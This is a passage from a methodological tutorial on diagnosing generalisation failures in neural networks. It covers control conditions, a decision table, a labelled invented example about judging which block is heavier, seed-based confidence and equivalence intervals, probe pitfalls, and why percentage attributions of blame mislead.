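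2. Write down what each explanation predicts for each control, and how large a difference will count.
3. Fix the training budget and the tuning effort for all conditions.
4. Run every condition with the same seeds and the same splits. Record the training accuracy and the answer to each held-out case.
5. Compare the results with the predictions.
6. Name the explanations that still fit, and an experiment that would separate them.

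Predictions provide little evidence if the experimenter writes them after seeing the results, because some explanation fits almost any pattern. In the Collatz study, Gomezjurado Gonzalez planned three comparisons between number bases before training and counted a difference only if it had the predicted sign and was larger than the difference between seeds.

Equal tuning effort means running the same number of trials for each condition and choosing each condition's best setting on validation cases taken from the training set. Using the same settings for every condition would favour the one they were originally chosen for. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports that tuning leaves about as much variation in results as random starting weights do, so a lucky search can look like a small effect.

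The network should also fit its training cases in every condition where memorisation is possible. If the network with the oracle input reaches only 80% in training, its held-out score may be low just because training stopped too early. The experimenter should then train longer in all conditions.

### The decision table

The table applies when the original network fits its training cases but does poorly on held-out items. The two encoder columns give the score of a probe for the needed property. The probe is trained on separate cases in which no shortcut predicts that property. In the oracle column, the network's own later layers learn from the stated variables, whereas the changed learner receives the original inputs.

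| Uninformative input | Arbitrary code | Untrained encoder | Trained representation | Oracle input | Changed learner | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| floor | floor | low | low | high | low | Information absent from the input |
| floor | floor | high | low | high | high with a new encoder | Information lost in the encoder |
| floor | floor | low with few labels, high with many | low with few labels, high with many | high | high with more data | Information present but costly to extract |
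| floor | floor | any | high | low | high | Learner's bias |
| floor | floor | any | high | low | low, and learners disagree with each other | Rule undetermined by the data |
| floor | floor | any | high | high | high | Undecided: costly to extract, or bias towards a cue that the oracle omits |
| floor | floor | high | low | low | not yet run | Undecided: the encoder loses information, and something else is wrong too |
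| above floor | any | any | any | any | any | Undecided: the test leaks the answer |
| floor | above floor | any | any | any | any | Undecided: the held-out items or their codes overlap with the training set |

Reading the table from left to right takes you from results to a verdict, and reading it from right to left gives the predictions for step 2. The uninformative input and the arbitrary code mainly check the test itself, so a surprising result in either of those columns has to be explained before the other columns can be interpreted.

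The verdict "absent from the input" depends on which readers the experimenter has tried, because encrypted text would produce the same row of results even though it contains the information. Li and Shen (2026) point out in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* that a probe can fail because information is missing, because its allowed rules are too restrictive, or because its training went badly. The verdict is much safer when there is a physical reason for the information to be missing, such as an out-of-focus camera.

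"Rule undetermined by the data" also needs a further test. This verdict means that none of the learners tried had a suitable bias and that several plausible rules fit the data. If it is correct, adding a few training cases on which those rules disagree will repair the failure. If the network still fails, the experimenter should reconsider the learner.

Real studies often end in one of the undecided rows. Zare ran several controls on REVE, a pretrained encoder of electrical brain recordings. On a Korean dataset of dementia and milder impairment, the pretrained encoder had an AUROC of 0.570, lower than the 0.667 of a version with fully random weights. On seizure detection, pretraining raised the score from 0.691 to 0.793. But a conventional classifier using hand-designed features reached 0.739, and the 95% interval for REVE's advantage over it ran from −0.36 to 11.22 percentage points, which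 includes zero. No task met all four of the study's conditions for crediting the pretrained encoder.

### An invented example: which block is heavier?

This example, including its numbers, is invented. A network is given photographs of two blocks and must output which is heavier. Blocks come in ten sizes and eight materials, and a block's weight is its volume times the density of its material. The experimenter has 40 blocks, trains on 30 and holds out 10. Every size and every material occurs in the training set, so each held-out block is new but has a familiar size and material.

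Thirty blocks make 30 × 29/2 = 435 training pairs, and ten make 45 test pairs. The network sees each pair in both left-right orders, so guessing gives 50%. The obvious rival rule, choosing the larger block, gets about 90% of the training pairs right but only 28 of the 45 test pairs, or 62%, because the test set includes several small, dense blocks.

In the arbitrary-code condition, each block gets its own random vector. The oracle input has one unit for each size and one for each material, with separate units for the left and right blocks. It doesn't include the weight, so the network still has to combine size and material. Linear probes give each block a score, and the block with the higher score counts as the heavier. The probes learn from 300 further blocks that no network sees, because thirty would be too few to tell a missing property from a badly trained probe. Each accuracy is an average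 over ten seeds.

| Condition | Accuracy on its own training cases | Accuracy on held-out blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, original network | 99% | 61% |
| Uninformative input: photographs reshuffled on every pass | 50% | 50% |
| Arbitrary codes | 99% | 50% |
| Probe on untrained encoder | 84% | 81% |
| Probe on trained encoder | 66% | 62% |
| Oracle input, scenario A | 99% | 95% |
| Oracle input, scenario B | 99% | 63% |

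There is no sign of a leak with the uninformative input. With arbitrary codes, the network memorises the order of the thirty training blocks, so its 99% training accuracy on photographs is not evidence that it uses size or material. Photographs do raise accuracy on held-out blocks by 11 points. To find the source of this gain, the experimenter checks the individual answers. The original network is right on 93% of the 28 held-out pairs in which the larger block is heavier, and on 8% of the 17 in which it is lighter. It has evidently learned to choose the larger block and memorised the training pairs that break this rule.

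The photographs contain information beyond size, since a probe on the untrained encoder reaches 81%. Training lowers the probe's score to 62%, which is what size alone would give.

In scenario A, the later layers learn the rule from the same thirty blocks once they receive size and material directly as input. These results match the second row of the table, so the verdict is that the encoder lost information about the material. If a probe with a hidden layer also stays near 62%, that information is less likely to survive in a nonlinear form. The experimenter should work on the encoder, for instance by also training it to name the material. The repaired network might not reach 95%, because no reader has yet scored above 81% using the photographs.

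This verdict locates the fault but does not fully explain it. The encoder may have dropped the material because size was enough for most training pairs, in which case the training data and the learner's bias both contributed.

In scenario B, the oracle input raises accuracy by only two points. The encoder has also lost the information here, but restoring it would not be enough, because the later layers fail even when the input includes it explicitly. The verdict is "undecided" because the remaining fault could be in either the thirty blocks or the later layers.

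### A changed learner overturns a hasty verdict

Even if information is not the problem in scenario B, thirty blocks may be too few to reveal the role of material, and the laboratory would need to buy more. We can test this by replacing the later layers with ones that learn one number for each size and one for each material, add the two numbers for each block, and choose the block with the higher total. This suits the task because the logarithm of a block's weight is the logarithm of its volume plus the logarithm of its density. With only 18 numbers to learn, the additive layers cannot memorise individual pairs.

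| Input | Original later layers | Additive later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 61% | 64% |
| Oracle input | 63% | 94% |

With the oracle input, the additive layers reach 94% from the same thirty blocks. The data were therefore sufficient for a learner with this assumption built in, and the original later layers failed because of their inductive bias. When the additive layers receive photographs through an encoder, they score only 64%, so they need the information about material that the encoder loses. The claim that information is not the problem was therefore also wrong. The network in scenario B has two faults, and repairing only one of them gains almost nothing.

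### Comparing scores across seeds

Ten seeds tested on 90 ordered pairs produce 900 answers, but these aren't independent, because all 90 answers in a run depend on the same starting weights and order of training cases. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore treat seeds as the units of replication in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, where they trained language models with random rewards, and they note that 200 test questions don't provide 200 seeds. Saved checkpoints don't add units either, and *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats them as repeated measurements of one run.

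Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, simulated comparisons between two training methods. When seeds caused most of the variation, 95% intervals computed by resampling only the test items contained the true difference about 53% of the time. Adding runs didn't help, because the calculation still left out the variation between runs.

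Each seed should also have fresh random codes, because if all ten seeds share one codebook, the result may depend on an accident of that codebook. Drawing three codebooks per seed gives 30 runs but only ten independent units, so each seed's three scores should be averaged before analysis. *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* (2026) handles the random feedback weights of its training method in this way.

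Pairing makes the comparison more precise. For each seed k, the experimenter subtracts one condition's score from the other's to get a difference d_k. With n seeds, the 95% interval is

mean(d) ± t × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences and t is the critical value of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Suppose that in scenario B the oracle input adds 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4. For ten seeds, t is 2.26 and the interval runs from −0.9 to 4.9 points.

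This interval includes zero, so many papers would report "no significant difference", which many readers would take to mean no difference. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends fixing in advance the smallest difference that would matter, then testing whether the data exclude differences that large in both directions. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% interval lies inside the margin. Here the 90% interval runs from −0.3 to 4.3, so with a margin of 5 points fixed beforehand, the experimenter can say that the oracle input made no important difference to the original layers. The smallest margin these data support is 4.3 points, and *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports this kind of figure instead of a yes-or-no result.

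With two seeds and the same mean and standard deviation, the 90% interval would run from about −16 to 20 points. Knopov and Shvai describe an earlier study that tried to show, with two runs of each, that two training methods were equivalent within 0.01 AUROC. The methods differed by less than 0.006, but an experiment of that size would show equivalence only about 3% of the time. Reaching 80% would take twelve runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal. The number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the margin. For the blocks, showing equivalence within 2 points with 80% probability would take about 35 paired seeds.

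A few failed runs are weak evidence too. If a changed learner fails in all eight runs, the 95% interval for its true success rate still extends to 36.9%, as Mao and colleagues calculate for their own runs. The best run is also a poor summary. In one of their conditions, the best of 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the average rose by 4.5 points.

More seeds can't make up for a narrow test set, because all these intervals are based on the same ten held-out blocks, and one unusual block appears in 9 of the 45 pairs. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* finds that the train-test split causes much more variation than the starting weights. The experimenter should therefore repeat the comparison on several splits of the same design. Raste, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms*, recommend giving all learners the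 same subsets, so that a difficult split affects them equally.

The p-value formula for comparisons with reinitialised networks also applies to shuffled labels. With n permutations, the p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), which is the chance that the real score ranks first when the labels are unrelated to the inputs. For 20 permutations, the minimum is 0.048.

Some programs instead divide the number of shuffled scores that are at least as high as the real one by n, which can give a p-value of zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that this makes false positives too common. With 20 permutations and a 5% threshold, the actual false positive rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. In a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each, about 30 genes would have a p-value of zero even if none had any effect.

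### Common wrong inferences

| Inference | Observation that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Training accuracy is near 100%, so the input contains what the rule needs | The network fits arbitrary codes equally well |
| A probe can read the property, so training taught the network to compute it | The probe does as well on an untrained encoder or the raw input |
| The probe beats shuffled labels, so the network has learned the property | A probe on an untrained network beats them too |
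| The probe fails, so the information is absent | A stronger probe, or the same probe with more labels, succeeds |
| The probe succeeds, so the encoder is not at fault | The network works once it receives the exact variables |
| The answers are wrong, so the representation lacks the information | Another output layer gets the right answers from the same representation |
| Deleting the probe's direction changes nothing, so the network doesn't use the property | A new probe can still read the property after the deletion |
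| The oracle input repairs the failure, so the original input lacked information | The network also succeeds on the original input once a competing cue is gone |
| The oracle input doesn't help, so the training data are inadequate | Another learner succeeds with the same data |
| A second learner fails too, so information is missing | Both learners make the errors that one rival rule predicts |
| The difference is not significant, so the conditions are equal | The interval includes differences large enough to matter |

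Shuffled labels are an easy baseline to beat. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) used probes to identify which of an agent's tool calls depended on earlier ones. A probe on an untrained network beat shuffled labels by 0.159 in AUROC, with p < 0.005, about the smallest p-value that 200 permutations can give. But its AUROC was 0.755, lower than the 0.792 of a probe that used only the positions of the calls.

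A probe can score well even when the fault is in the encoder rather than in later layers. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) started with an exact simulator of a pole balancing on a cart and damaged one part at a time. When they added noise to the predicted motion, probes still read the state perfectly, but the controller's reward fell. When they kept the motion exact and damaged the encoder, probe scores stayed high, but small encoding errors grew with each predicted step and made predictions further ahead useless.

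A model's internal representation can contain information that its output layer does not yet use. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines the language model Pythia-1B early in training, at step 1,000. After "The keys to the cabinet", the model's output layer ranked "is" above "are". The finished model's output layer, applied to the same internal representation, ranked "are" above "is". Linear probes also recovered whether the subject was singular or plural before the model's answers reflected it.

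Deleting a direction, like swapping one, leaves any other copies of the property intact. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a representation (y, y), which holds the same value twice. If the probe reads the first coordinate, deleting it leaves (0, y), so the property is still there. A network that uses the first coordinate fails anyway, while one that uses the second is unaffected. In one of Jiang's trained networks, a probe scored 0.987 before the deletion and a refitted one scored 0.988 afterwards. When Jiang removed directions until no linear probe beat chance, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, compared with under 3% when the same number of random directions was removed. After deleting a direction, researchers should therefore train a new probe before drawing a conclusion.

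### Why percentages of blame rarely make sense

A statement such as "60% of the failure is due to missing information and 40% to bias" can be misleading, because the percentages can depend on the order in which we remove the repairs. In scenario B, the original network scores 61% and the network with both repairs scores 94%, a gap of 33 points. If we remove the added information first, accuracy falls by 30 points to 64%, and restoring the original layers lowers it by another 3, so missing information accounts for 91% of the gap. If we restore the original layers first, accuracy falls by 31 points to 63%, and removing the information lowers it by another 2, so missing information accounts for only 6%.

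Both calculations are correct and use the same four scores. They give different results because the effect of the information depends on the learner. We can measure this interaction as the gain from both repairs minus the gains from each alone, which is 33 − 2 − 3 = 28 points. The Shapley value from game theory, which averages over the possible orders of repair, would assign 16 points to information and 17 to the learner. This would mislead anyone deciding what to repair first, because the repairs gain only 2 and 3 points on their own.

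An additive split is possible if we fix the order in advance. Li and Shen study a controller that chooses whether a language model should assist with a request, ask for clarification or decline. The controller sees only a few features of the model's internal state. They divide its excess loss into three parts:

- the information gap, between the best choice with full knowledge of the case and the best possible rule that uses only those features;
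- the accessibility gap, between that rule and the best rule in the family the controller is allowed to use;
- the fitting gap, between the best allowed rule and the one that training produced.

In one illustration, two requests look identical to the controller, but human ratings favour assisting with one and declining the other. With full knowledge, the average loss is 0.05. A controller that must treat both requests alike does best by declining both, with a loss of 0.3125. No change to its training can remove the 0.2625 gap.

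The three gaps always add up to the total, and all three can be positive at once. The split holds only for one distribution of cases, one family of rules and one measure of loss. It also counts information first, comparing the two states of knowledge under the best possible rules. For the blocks, this would resemble the calculation that attributed 91% of the failure to missing information, although improving the input alone gained only 2 points.

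Interactions also occur in real experiments. Mao and colleagues trained two versions of the language model OLMo-2, the later one slightly further through pretraining, on the same stored answers and random rewards. On answers written by the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. On answers written by the later version, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. Changing the learner added 3.9 points with the first set of answers and 10.8 with the second, though gains varied widely between runs. In the Collatz experiments, a trained encoder made a large difference with 1,000 training numbers but did not change the final accuracy with 50,000.

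The line between information and bias depends partly on where the experimenter puts the knowledge. Ebtekar and colleagues compare learners with an ideal general-purpose predictor that favours short programs and has access to all existing information. A learner can beat this predictor only to the extent that its own code contains additional information about the data. The additive layers in the blocks example contain the information that size and material contribute separately to the logarithm of the weight. The experimenter could have supplied similar information by adding training blocks or stating each block's weight in the input, and the same improvement would then have counted as better data or better information.

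Percentages are reasonable when the interaction is close to zero. If the four scores were 61% with no repair, 71% with better information, 76% with a better learner and 86% with both, better information would add 10 points and the better learner 15, in either order. Whether the interaction is close to zero also depends on the scale. In log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers, the same information would add 0.45 with the original learner and 0.66 with the better one. Reporting all four scores and the amount of training data lets readers work out what each repair would gain.
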